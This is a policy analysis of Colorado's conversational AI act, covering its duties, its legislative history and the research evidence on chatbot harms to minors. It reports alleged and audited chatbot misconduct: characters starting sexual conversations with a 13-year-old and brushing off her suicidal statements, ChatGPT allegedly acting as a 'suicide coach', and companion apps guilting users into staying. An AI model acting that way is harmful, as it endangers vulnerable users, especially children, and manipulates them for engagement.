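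Operators should assume that the act requires "technically feasible" measures for sexual content and "reasonable" measures for emotional dependence. The Senate could have aligned the two standards later, but the Colorado Department of Law, which enforces the act, treats them as different. Its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), the formal explanation filed with the draft rules, attributes "technically feasible measures" to paragraph (2)(c) of the signed act and "reasonable measures" to paragraph (2)(d). The draft rules make the same distinction and list separate factors for each. This is much better evidence than a one-sentence summary, which has no legal force.

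"Reasonable" ordinarily allows a company to weigh a safeguard's cost against its benefit. Healthier Colorado (2026), an advocacy group that supported the bill, argues that technical feasibility depends only on whether a system can do something, regardless of expense. If that is right, a small start-up could cite its limited budget to defend weak safeguards against emotional dependence, but not to defend weak filters for sexual content.

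Treating the two differently is sensible because a filter can often recognize a single sexually explicit passage, whereas dependence may build up over weeks of messages that each look harmless.

### Privacy and parental tools

Operators must comply with the Colorado Privacy Act, the state's general law on personal data, as it applies to minors. They must also give minors tools to manage their privacy and account settings. These tools must let minors control whether the service keeps information from earlier sessions to personalize later ones, and whether the company uses their data to train the service.

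The choices about memory and training both affect companionship. A chatbot that remembers a girl's quarrel with her best friend is more useful to her, but also harder to stop using. The House text sets no default for either choice. The August draft would keep both memory and training off until the minor changes the setting.

Operators must also give parents and guardians tools to manage the same settings. The introduced bill required these tools outright for children under 13, but only "as appropriate, based on relevant risks" for older minors. The House deleted that qualification, and amendment L.019 then merged the two provisions into one duty that covers every minor.

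The House text gives parents a right to manage settings but no access to what their children write. It also does not specify who prevails when a 17-year-old turns the memory on and her father turns it off, or how a company should check that he is her father. The defeated amendment L.017 would have required rules on parents' access and on verifying who they are.

### The daily disclosure to everyone else

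Operators must also tell adults that they are talking to AI. The introduced bill required this only where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the service was human. The House removed that condition, under which a company could have argued that nobody who downloads an AI companion thinks it is human.

An operator must make the disclosure at the start of a user's first interaction each day, and again whenever the user asks. It must also either repeat the disclosure at least every three hours in a continuous interaction or keep it permanently visible. Camacho's L.008 added the second option.

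The notice schedule for adults is lighter than the one for minors. If an adult opens an app five times in a day, the operator must show one opening notice, compared with five for a minor unless the operator uses a permanent label. This makes the meaning of "continuous" more important for adults. If every short break ended an interaction, an adult could use a chatbot on and off all day and see only the opening notice.

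### Suicide and self-harm

The crisis protocol applies to every user, regardless of the operator's estimate of their age. A prompt about suicidal ideation or self-harm triggers it. The House text defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, whether or not the person means to die.

The protocol must include a referral to a suicide hotline, a crisis text line or something similar. The introduced bill required only "reasonable efforts" to refer the user to a crisis service, but the House removed those words. A referral to the police does not count, probably because fear of a police visit could stop people from telling a chatbot how they feel, though the bill does not give a reason.

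The House also required "escalation procedures for repeated or severe crisis indicators" without describing the procedures. An operator might pass the conversation to a trained employee, show the hotline number more prominently or lock the chat until the user responds. The August draft defines the indicators more closely than the procedures. Indicators are "repeated" if they recur across a user's interactions, and "severe" if a validated method shows a heightened risk. One such method is the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of questions about suicidal thoughts and behavior.

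Neither the House text nor the official summary contains a separate duty to keep a chatbot from describing methods of suicide. Operators must report to the attorney general any protocols they have adopted to prevent harmful responses, and an operator with none would have to say so.

### Posing as a professional

An operator may not state in its advertising, its interface or the chatbot's output that the output comes from a licensed professional, that such a professional endorses it, or that it is equivalent to a professional's services.

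The list of professions in the introduced bill covered health care, law, accounting and financial planning. The House dropped accountants and financial planners and added mental health professionals and dietitians, which brought the list closer to the kinds of advice people seek from companion apps.

The introduced bill prohibited anything that "indicates or implies" professional status, and did not require the attorney general to prove what the operator knew. The House text prohibits only what "states" that status, and only if the operator acts knowingly or recklessly.

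A character called Dr. Ellen who has a white coat and a calm voice and never mentions a license clearly *implies* that she is a doctor, but it is debatable whether anything about her *states* it. The test in the August draft is what a reasonable user would believe, which restores some of the breadth that the House removed. The Department of Law says the rule tries to separate false representation from role-play and fiction, so a courtroom drama with an AI lawyer should be allowed. A companion app that advertises therapy may also be subject to the therapy act.

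### The annual report

Starting on July 1, 2027, operators must report annually to the attorney general's office. The House text requires four things in the report:

- the number of crisis referrals in the preceding calendar year;
- any protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation or self-harm by users;
- any protocols for preventing certain chatbot responses about suicide or self-harm;
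- any further metrics that the attorney general considers necessary to judge whether the safeguards work.

The House added the last item, and the attorney general has used it to propose a much longer report. The report must not identify users, and operators don't have to disclose trade secrets. The attorney general's office must publish data from the reports on its website.

It is unclear which year the first report should cover. In July 2027 the "preceding calendar year" is 2026, when the act did not yet require any referrals. The August draft makes the first report due by July 1, 2027 but has it cover all of 2027, so the department will need to correct the year or the deadline.

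### A four-hour session with a companion app

In a hypothetical case, a 15-year-old girl uses a companion app from 6 p.m. to 10 p.m. one day in February 2027. The app's operator already knows her age and has chosen to show periodic notices instead of a permanent label.

| Time | What happens | What the act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Before 6:00 | She and her mother can open the account settings | Tools for both of them, including control over memory and the use of her data for training |
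| 6:00 | She starts talking to her usual character | A clear notice that she is interacting with AI and not a human |
| 6:40 | She asks whether the character is a real person | An answer that it is AI, although she saw the notice 40 minutes earlier |
| 7:15 | The app is about to give her a surprise bonus for staying | No bonus, if the company times such rewards unpredictably in order to increase engagement |
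| 7:45 | She mentions that her friends have invited her out | Reasonable measures to keep the character from pleading loneliness or turning her against her friends |
| 8:20 | She sends a sexual message | Technically feasible measures against a sexual reply, and a protocol under which the service stops engaging |
| 9:00 | Three hours have passed | A second notice that she is interacting with AI |
| 9:30 | She writes that she has been cutting herself | A referral to a hotline, text line or other crisis service |
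| 9:50 | She writes that she wants to die | Another response under the crisis protocol, now with the escalation procedure |
| 10:00 | She closes the app | Nothing further that evening |

A permanent on-screen label would replace the notices at 6:00 and 9:00, but not the answer at 6:40. If she stopped for half an hour to eat, the evening would still count as one interaction under the August draft, and the second notice would stay at 9:00. If the company treated her return as a new interaction, it would have to show her a notice when she came back.

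The House text does not require the company to limit the session's length, message her parents or suggest that she take a break, even after 9:50. The company must count its crisis referrals and would include them in the report for 2027 that it files in 2028.

If she had given a false birth date when she signed up and the company had accepted a mistaken estimate that she was 19, she would still get the opening notice, the honest answer, the second notice at 9:00 and the crisis referrals, because adults get those too. The company would not yet have to protect her from rewards, sexual content or emotional dependence. But if she wrote at 6:20 that she had just turned 15 and was struggling with ninth-grade algebra, the company would have strong evidence of her real age and would risk breaking the law by ignoring it for the rest of the night.

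## What evidence is there that chatbots harm young people, and that these duties help?

Senator Jodeh, one of the chatbot act's sponsors, said that two-thirds of American teenagers use conversational AI and about one-third use it every day, The Gazette reported. The figures probably come from a Pew Research Center survey, which found that 64 percent of teenagers use chatbots and 28 percent use them daily (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025, *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*). "Two-thirds" is a fair rounding, but "one-third" is a little high, even allowing for the survey's margin of error of 3.3 percentage points.

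Pew surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 online between September 25 and October 9, 2025. The polling firm Ipsos reached them through their parents, who belonged to a panel that Ipsos recruits mainly by picking home addresses at random. Pew then weighted the answers to match the national population of teenagers who live with their parents. The method is sound, but many people drop out along the way. Of the 2,067 eligible parents who responded, 449 would not let Pew contact their child. If those parents were more worried than other parents about what their children do online, weighting by age, race and income would not correct for that difference.

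Pew Research Center's survey of teenagers measures chatbot use and provides very little evidence of whether chatbots cause harm. Pew asked about chatbots "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai," so a girl who checks her algebra counts the same as one who talks to an AI boyfriend late at night. Far more teenagers used ChatGPT (59 percent) than Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters (9 percent). Character.AI use was twice as common in households earning less than $75,000 a year (14 percent) as in richer ones (7 percent). Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that just over half of teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork and 12 percent had received emotional support from them.

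CBS News' *Colorado family sues AI chatbot company after daughter's suicide* cites a survey in which 72 percent of teenagers had used AI companions. That is more than the share who used any chatbot in Pew's survey, so the two surveys must have defined their terms differently or sampled different groups of teenagers. Pew's figures of 9 and 12 percent are a better guide to how many teenagers the act's rules on emotional dependence are likely to matter to.

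The sponsors' claims about harm rested mostly on individual cases. Representative Camacho told The Colorado Sun (2026) that he brought the bill after constituents reported that chatbots had "sexually groomed" their children, who then harmed themselves. The best documented Colorado case is that of a 13-year-old girl from Thornton, a Denver suburb.

### The death of Juliana Peralta

Juliana Peralta died by suicide in November 2023. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, told CBS News she learned only afterwards that Juliana had been using Character.AI every day, mostly to talk to a character named Hero. Montoya alleges that characters on the app started sexual conversations with Juliana, and that when Juliana repeatedly told Hero she wanted to die, it replied with pep talks and promises to always be there for her.

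Juliana's parents sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2025 (*Montoya v. Character Technologies*, as Law360 lists the case). They sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders, Google and Google's parent Alphabet, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center, the firm that filed the suit. The parents allege that Character.AI's maker deliberately programmed its chatbots to foster dependency and isolate children from their families. Character.AI offered its sympathies and said it invests "tremendous resources" in safety. Google said it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's technology.

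These allegations are unlikely to be tested at trial. Google and Character.AI settled lawsuits in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026), a much weaker source, reports that the Colorado case was among them and that the terms are sealed.

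Character.AI, which has barred minors from its chatbots, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company is still operating while it looks for a buyer, and the court approved the bidding rules on November 4, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Whoever runs the service in January 2027 will have an operator's duties under the act.

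A single case can't establish that a chatbot caused a death. Montoya attributes the sharp decline in her daughter's mental health to the app, and she may be right, but a girl may also turn to a chatbot because she is already unhappy. The case is better evidence that the app was defective, whatever caused her death. If the conversations went as Montoya describes, a product that millions of people had downloaded answered a child's repeated statements about suicide without sending her to anyone who could help. The act's crisis protocol addresses that defect directly.

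The case gives less support to some of the other duties. Montoya did not know that Juliana had the app and thought she was texting friends, so parental settings would not have helped her. Nothing in Montoya's account suggests that Juliana thought Hero was human. But the protocol requiring a service to stop engaging with sexual prompts comes almost directly from this case. The Miami Herald's *Colorado Senate approves bill regulating AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Senator Mullica, whose district includes Thornton, cited Juliana's death when he proposed shutting down such conversations.

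Another death raised in the debate is probably not evidence about chatbots. The Gazette included Lori and Avery Schott, whose 18-year-old daughter Annalee died in 2020, among parents whose children died by suicide "after conversing with chatbots." *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports instead that Annalee died after becoming addicted to social media. The date supports Wilson's account, since ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022.

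### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

The act's most frequent duty is to tell people that they are talking to AI. This would help if users were confused about it or if a reminder made them less attached to the chatbot, but there is little evidence of either.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on political persuasion in which some participants saw a label saying that they would be talking to AI, others saw a disclosure of the chatbot's persuasive intent, and a control group saw neither. Afterwards, 98 percent of the control group correctly answered that they had talked to an AI chatbot, compared with 99 percent of those who saw the label. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, but almost all of them would have known they were talking to AI without it.

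These were short conversations about public policy, unlike a teenager's months of talking with a companion chatbot. But studies of emotional use point in the same direction. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), which sorted users' accounts into themes, found that people attached emotional significance to their conversations with AI "despite knowing they are artificial."

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot could make things worse. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their argument. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or tell the whole school. Confiding deepens attachment, so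 a reminder might strengthen the bond it is supposed to weaken. Someone who already feels isolated could also feel more alone after being told that their one source of support is not a person. In the most extreme cases, the researchers warn, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

The paper is an opinion piece that draws on earlier studies of why people confide in chatbots. The authors did not run an experiment comparing users who got reminders with users who did not, and they call for research on when to send reminders and when to withhold them. Neither the harm nor the benefit of reminders has been established, but the act requires them.

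They expect reminders to do the most damage in emotionally intense conversations, and a notice that appears every three hours can easily interrupt one. Operators can instead use a permanent on-screen label, which avoids such interruptions, and those that take the warning seriously have a good reason to prefer it.

The duty to answer honestly when a user asks is easier to defend, because it reaches the few people who are unsure at the moment they want to know, without burdening anyone else.

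In the persuasion experiment, disclosing persuasive intent also reduced persuasion. This suggests that people may respond more to learning a chatbot's purpose than to learning that it is AI. A notice that a companion app makes more money the longer its users stay might therefore influence users more than one that says "this is AI." Nobody has shown that it would, and Colorado does not require such a notice.

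A notice is also poorly suited to dependence that grows out of routine use, the subject of *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026). Someone who started using a chatbot for homework and came to rely on it for comfort would not have learned anything they needed from the notice at any point.

### Statements about suicide

When the sponsors introduced the bill, Senator Carson said that conversational AI "has been shown to encourage suicidal ideation," according to Healthier Colorado's *Bipartisan Legislation Introduced to Protect Coloradans in the Age of AI Adoption* (2026). People have alleged this about adult users as well as minors. The Colorado Sun mentions a lawsuit in which the mother of a Colorado man who killed himself claims that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach." If her claim is true, it supports the legislature's decision to apply the crisis protocol to users of every age.

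*Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a 2025 review of research on human-like technology, also warns that chatbots can encourage self-harm and suicide in people with mental illness, and may delay referral to a human while a patient's depression gets worse. But the review did not test current models, and many of the findings it gathers are about systems older than the ones teenagers use now. Other researchers have reported that talking to a chatbot can ease suicidal thoughts.

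Carson's claim is therefore defensible if it means that some chatbots have done this in some conversations. But it doesn't establish how often this happens, which a legislator would need to know to compare the danger with the possible benefit. A test of one model also goes out of date quickly. By the time Montoya spoke to CBS News, Character.AI had changed the product that Juliana used, and it now displayed a message that "help is available" when users mentioned words associated with suicide.

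A referral to a hotline corrects the failure that Montoya describes, in which a child talks about dying and nothing happens. Whether it helps beyond that depends on whether the person calls or texts. If Campos-Castillo is right that people confide in a chatbot because it is not human, they may be reluctant to contact a hotline staffed by people. Some will still call, but others may learn not to mention suicide to the chatbot, which would leave them without help.

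Montoya considers the pop-up message inadequate and wants companies to bring in a person when a user mentions suicide. The act permits this as an "escalation procedure" but doesn't require it. A person has a better chance of reaching someone who won't make a call, but company employees would then read some of their customers' most private messages.

In their basic form, the annual reports count referrals, so they will not show whether those referrals help. If an operator makes 4,000 referrals one year and 6,000 the next, its users may be in more distress, it may have more users, or its software may have become better at detecting distress. To learn whether referrals work, the state would need to know how many people followed them and what happened next. Operators could count how many users tap the link to a crisis line, with reasonable privacy safeguards, but finding out what happened to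 those users would take a proper study.

### Telling a 17-year-old from an adult

An operator that compares a government ID with a live photo will rarely be wrong by much about a user's age. Methods that require less from the user, such as software that estimates age from a face or online behavior, are less precise, and their errors matter most near age 18. Software that is typically off by two or three years will seldom mistake a 40-year-old for a child, but it can't reliably distinguish a high school junior from a college freshman.

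A hypothetical example, not based on any particular product, shows how large the problem can be. It assumes that an operator's age estimates follow a bell curve centered on the user's true age, with about two-thirds falling within three years of it. The operator tests 1,000 users at each of four exact ages and treats everyone whose estimate falls below a cutoff as a minor. The table gives the approximate number of mistakes per 1,000 users for three cutoffs.

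| True age | Mistake | Cutoff at 15 | Cutoff at 18 | Cutoff at 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Treated as an adult | 370 | 90 | 10 |
| 17 | Treated as an adult | 750 | 370 | 90 |
| 19 | Treated as a minor | 90 | 370 | 750 |
| 25 | Treated as a minor | Fewer than 1 | 10 | 90 |

With a cutoff of 18, the software classifies more than a third of 17-year-olds as adults and the same share of 19-year-olds as minors. Raising the cutoff to 21 correctly restricts most 17-year-olds, but also restricts three out of four 19-year-olds. Avoiding both mistakes requires better estimates or a second check for people near the cutoff.

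The mix of users also affects who gets restricted. If the service has 20,000 users aged 25 and only 1,000 aged 17, a cutoff at 21 restricts about 1,800 of the 25-year-olds and 910 of the 17-year-olds. Most of the restricted users would then be adults, even though the software is right about 91 percent of each age group.

The act sets a "clear and convincing" test for ignoring signs that a user is a minor. An operator could read the test as permission to act only when its software is confident, which amounts to setting a low cutoff. In the example, the column for 15 shows that such a cutoff would leave three-quarters of the 17-year-olds and more than a third of the 14-year-olds without the protections for minors. The draft rule against treating an inconclusive estimate as proof of adulthood would prevent much of this, so it may do more for teenagers than any improvement in the software.

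If an operator mistakes a minor for an adult, the minor gets only the protections that adults get. An adult mistaken for a minor loses access to erotic or romantic role-play, and their account may offer controls to their parents. They can usually fix this by proving their age, but that means giving a chatbot company a document or a photo. Even if this takes only a minute, it is a real loss of privacy for someone who uses the chatbot to discuss their health or sexuality.

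Bloomberg Government reports that Meta and Character.AI have banned minors from their AI chatbots. Companies with a ban still have to estimate ages, and each mistake has worse consequences. The 19-year-old in the example would lose the whole service, and the 17-year-old mistaken for an adult would get the adult version.

### Companion chatbots and emotional dependence

Researchers know more about emotional dependence than about the other harms, and they have run several randomized trials on it. These trials assign participants to chatbots at random, so a difference between the groups at the end is probably an effect of the chatbot. But the participants were adults or university students.

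*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative study for Colorado's purposes. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and two other organizations, made an open language model more or less "relationship-seeking" by adjusting its internal calculations instead of giving it written instructions. The model expressed simulated emotions, claimed to have lived through things and showed an interest in building a relationship when this behavior was turned up, and was cold and formal when it was turned down. The researchers made five versions and assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. For comparison, another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

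At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants with relationship-seeking versions nevertheless showed growing attachment. They reported more sadness than the others when conversations ended, by 6 points on average over the month, and their sadness grew faster. They also relied on the chatbot slightly more. After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health. Participants came to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less, which the researchers compare to the early stages of dependence on other things.

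This study is the best evidence for the act's rule on simulated emotional dependence, because the researchers varied roughly the behavior that the rule addresses, and this changed users' attachment. The effects were modest, and four weeks of short sessions in a supervised study is little exposure compared with what a heavy user gets. Teenagers may react more strongly than adults, or differently.

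In the study, attachment was highest with the moderately relationship-seeking versions, and the most intense ones put people off. An operator that filters out only the crudest statements, such as a chatbot's plea not to be left alone, could therefore end up with a product that people become more attached to. That risk favors the House's decision to cover how a company structures and optimizes its responses, as well as individual statements. The study also supports applying the rule to general assistants. A third of the participants had already used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the newer ones were more relationship-seeking.

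Other trials have found less evidence of harm, but little lasting benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Users who longed for connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and users who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, so companionship may not be what makes an app hard to put down.

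In a third trial, researchers assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, talk to a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only the students who texted a person were less lonely, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that the chatbot improved students' mood right after a conversation, but these improvements did not accumulate over the two weeks.

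That last detail helps to explain why other researchers have found clear benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. Participants who used one over a week felt less lonely after each use, largely because it made them feel heard. These results are compatible with the UBC trial if a companion gives relief for an hour or so but leaves the underlying loneliness unchanged. That hour with a companion may be worth a good deal to a teenager who has nobody to call on a bad night, but it is probably a loss if she would otherwise have called a friend.

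Surveys can reach people whom no trial would enroll, such as committed users of companion apps, but they can't separate cause from effect. Stanford researchers surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI and analyzed nearly 465,000 donated chat messages, according to ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users*. Fewer than 12 percent said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but more than half described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. People with few social ties who sought emotional support from it had lower well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The chatbot could be making isolated people feel worse, or people who already feel worse could be relying on it more.

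Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study with the same difficulty. Researchers combined two years of Reddit posts with interviews and found that companion use coincided with more signs of distress in users' language, though users also described real support.

Personal accounts show what dependence on chatbots is like. One user in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) wrote that chatbots had helped with depression and loneliness, while another wrote that relying on them was getting in the way of seeking help from friends, family or professionals. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else." Another missed the gifts and poems that their AI companion used to send. These accounts don't show how common such feelings are. *Human-like conversational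 agents as social partners*, a review of the field, similarly finds that researchers have documented dependence in some groups of users but have not measured how much of it chatbots cause across the population.

There is firmer evidence that companies design their products to keep people from leaving. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarizes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when a user said goodbye. Their chatbots tried to make users feel guilty, hinted at what they would miss or pretended to physically hold them back. The same research found that these tactics significantly increased engagement. A rule against them does not need proof that they cause lasting dependence, because pressuring a 14-year-old to stay when she is trying to leave is objectionable in itself. An operator can also find such messages by testing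 its own product, which is much easier than detecting dependence in a user. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, similarly recommends that chatbots let conversations end naturally and not express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves.

The evidence is more divided on memory, which the act lets minors switch off. According to the same study of teenagers, a chatbot that remembers personal details can deepen an emotional bond. Kirk and colleagues tested this with adults by giving only some versions of their model access to earlier conversations. Memory made no difference to how engaging or likeable people found the chatbot. A minor may still want to turn it off for privacy, but given these results, it would be unwise to rely on the setting to prevent dependence.

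## Does the phrase "technically feasible" leave the limit to the companies?

Some of the chatbot act's fiercest opponents were parents who had lost children and wanted a much stricter law. By the end of the session, their main complaint was about the phrase "technically feasible." The act requires operators to take "technically feasible" measures to keep chatbots from producing sexual content for minors, but it does not define the phrase. The critics say this lets companies decide what they can do. Healthier Colorado, the advocacy group that led the bill, says it makes companies do everything their systems are capable of, at any price. The act's wording does not fully support either claim.

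### The House hearing

The dispute began over a different phrase. The introduced bill required "reasonable measures," and it still did when the House Business Affairs and Labor Committee heard 22 witnesses on March 26. The Colorado General Assembly's record of the hearing shows where each of them stood:

| Position | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Against (6) | Dawn Reinfeld and Antonia Merzon of Blue Rising, a group that campaigns for children's safety online; Keri Rodrigues of the National Parents Union; Jason McBride of McBride Impact; Cynthia Montoya and Mandi Furniss, for themselves |
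| For (9) | Alexis Alltop of Healthier Colorado; Evie Hudak of the Colorado PTA; Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative; Hannah Ellman of the Colorado Coalition Against Sexual Assault; Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition; Christina Walker, for Verna Rolland; Erika Bodor, Elise Khong and Pablo Perrot, for themselves |
| To amend (6) | Jefferey Riester of the Department of Law; Alison Morgan of the Colorado Bankers Association; Michelle Gelroth of the Colorado Hospital Association; Stuart Jenkins of the Colorado Alliance of Boys & Girls Clubs; Warren Binford of the Kempe Foundation; January Montano of January's Advisory Group |
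| Neutral (1) | Daniel Hipp of Children and Screens |

No technology company is on the list. The banks and hospitals benefited from changes over the next few weeks. By April 20, the House text had exclusions for customer service bots and health care providers.

Montoya, whose daughter Juliana had used Character.AI, told the committee that "no bill is better than this bill," according to Colorado Newsline's *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn’t do enough to protect kids*. She argued that parents would believe the law protected their children when it did not. Merzon said the bill would write the status quo into law because operators would decide for themselves which measures were reasonable.

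Ellman, speaking for the bill, cited an analysis by two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative. It found that in 50 hours of conversation with Character.AI's chatbots, users who identified themselves as minors had about 600 harmful interactions, or one every five minutes. This is a reason to pass a law quickly, but also to doubt any law that trusts companies to choose their own safeguards.

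Representative Camacho, one of the sponsors, answered that "reasonable measures" was a well-known legal standard. He compared it to the duties of landlords to keep homes habitable and of technology companies to protect private data. This is a fair reply to Merzon, because a landlord can't settle a dispute over repairs just by calling them reasonable. The tenant can take him to court. But under Colorado's data security statute, which security procedures are reasonable depends on the nature and size of the business, so a small firm can do less than a large one.

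In October, Wilson presented the comparison as the sponsors' defense of the act's wording in general. Camacho made the comparison before "technically feasible" was in the bill, so it isn't evidence of what that phrase means.

The opponents also objected that day to an amendment the committee adopted, which replaced "minor users" with "minor account holders." The change would have left out children who used an adult's account. The opponents seem to have prevailed, since the Colorado General Assembly's April 20 text covers both groups.

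### How the phrase entered the bill

On April 20, Representative Brandi Bradley, a Littleton Republican, complained on the House floor that the bill's standards were undefined. She said one company might build strong protections while another did the bare minimum and still claimed to comply. Representative Mabrey replied that a coming amendment would replace "reasonable measures" with "technically feasible," according to The Center Square's *Colorado House advances bill restricting AI chatbots*. Camacho had already said some of the sponsors' amendments would raise the bill's standards.

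The sponsors offered "technically feasible" as a tougher test, to answer the charge that companies would set their own limits. The House adopted it for sexual content but kept "reasonable" for emotional dependence. Within three weeks, senators were objecting that the new phrase would also let companies set their own limits.

Senator Dylan Roberts, a Frisco Democrat, said the bill would let technology companies "write the rules for themselves," The Gazette reported. He argued that neither the bill nor any Colorado statute defined "technically feasible," so developers would define it themselves. He called the result immunity and predicted that the bill would "not do anything." Senator Lisa Frizell, a Castle Rock Republican, objected to the idea behind the phrase. She said a company that creates software has a responsibility to control it, and that "we have a much bigger problem" if it can't.

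Montoya took Frizell's view further in a statement before the Senate's final vote. She said companies that cannot stop their products from exploiting children should "keep them off the shelves," and she asked Governor Polis to veto the bill, according to the Miami Herald.

A good definition of "technically feasible" would address Roberts's complaint about who decides what is feasible. It would do little for Montoya, who objects to letting companies use technical difficulty as an excuse at all.

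Senators rejected an amendment to deal with the phrase. Senator Mullica told the newspaper that he had supported it. The amendment was probably L.025, the only Senate floor amendment that the Colorado General Assembly lists as lost.

Senator Matt Ball, a Denver Democrat, defended the bill as imperfect but far better than existing law, which did not address the subject.

### Who decides what is feasible?

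No court has interpreted the phrase, because the act's duties have not begun. But the critics overstate how much it lets companies decide. The House text does not leave feasibility to the operator's judgment, as a phrase like "measures that the operator considers feasible" would have done. If the attorney general sues, a court decides what was feasible, and it can weigh the company's opinion as evidence alongside testimony from outside engineers and what competitors have managed.

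In practice that opinion may matter a lot. The company knows its system better than anyone else, and the state would need internal documents and expert witnesses to contradict it. The problem is worse when a small firm builds a companion app on a model it licenses from someone else. The firm can truthfully say that it cannot retrain the model, and the dispute is then about what it could have added on top.

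Healthier Colorado (2026) calls the claim that companies set the limit "inaccurate." Its statement from the day Polis signed the bill, *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026), adds that the standard is "used across Colorado law" and excludes operational considerations as well as cost.

The press release doesn't name any statutes, but the phrase also appears in the Colorado Privacy Act, which gives people a right to a copy of their personal data in a form that is, "to the extent technically feasible," readily usable. In this modest precedent, the phrase limits what a company must provide to its customers, and the act does not explain how to measure feasibility.

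Until 2019, Colorado's oil and gas law directed regulators to prevent environmental harm while taking into account "cost-effectiveness and technical feasibility." The Colorado Supreme Court relied on that wording in *Colorado Oil and Gas Conservation Commission v. Martinez* (2019), when it upheld the regulators' refusal to take up a much stricter drilling rule. Legislators listed cost-effectiveness separately, which suggests that technical feasibility did not already include cost.

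The chatbot act's wording supports the same conclusion. It requires "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating age and "reasonable" measures against emotional dependence, so legislators evidently knew how to let a company cite expense as a defense. The paragraph on sexual content also had a word that allowed this, but they removed it. Healthier Colorado probably has the stronger argument on cost.

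Its press release overstates the requirement by adding that operators "must exhaust every effort available." The act requires "technically feasible measures," but not all such measures or the most effective ones. A filter that stops half of a chatbot's explicit replies is technically feasible, and so is one that stops a tenth of them. On the most literal reading, either would satisfy the paragraph.

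A court would be unlikely to accept that. Nobody can institute a measure that isn't feasible, so the phrase would add nothing. But the court would still have to decide how much more the act requires, and a company's lawyers could point to the missing "all" to argue for less.

### Two filters

To compare the readings, suppose that a chatbot with no filter would send minors 100,000 explicit replies a year. The operator has installed a filter that blocks 99 percent of them, so 1,000 get through. A better filter would block 99.9 percent and let 100 through, but it would cost another $2 million a year, or about $2,200 for each additional reply blocked.

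| Standard | Is the 99 percent filter enough? |
|---|---|
| "Technically feasible," if the operator decides | Yes, if the operator says that it is |
| "Technically feasible," if any workable measure will do | Yes, and a much worse filter would be too |
| "Technically feasible," as Healthier Colorado reads it | No, because a better filter exists |
| "Reasonable measures" | It depends on the harm, the cost and perhaps the operator's size |
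| A flat ban on explicit replies to minors | No, and the 99.9 percent filter would also fail |

Under "reasonable measures," a company with billions in revenue would have more trouble explaining why it had not spent the $2 million than a start-up with revenue of $3 million. Healthier Colorado's reading treats them alike, so the start-up would have to buy the better filter or stop serving minors. Under that reading, the requirement would also tighten automatically as filters improved, which is an advantage in a field that changes this quickly.

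That reading makes it hard to say how much an operator must do. An operator can run each reply through three filters, or ten, and can always block every explicit reply to minors by barring minors from the service. Lori Schott, one of the bereaved parents, fears that companies will do nothing where safety isn't feasible, but any company can switch a feature off. If the act required that, however, "technically feasible" would amount to the flat ban that Montoya wanted and the legislature did not pass.

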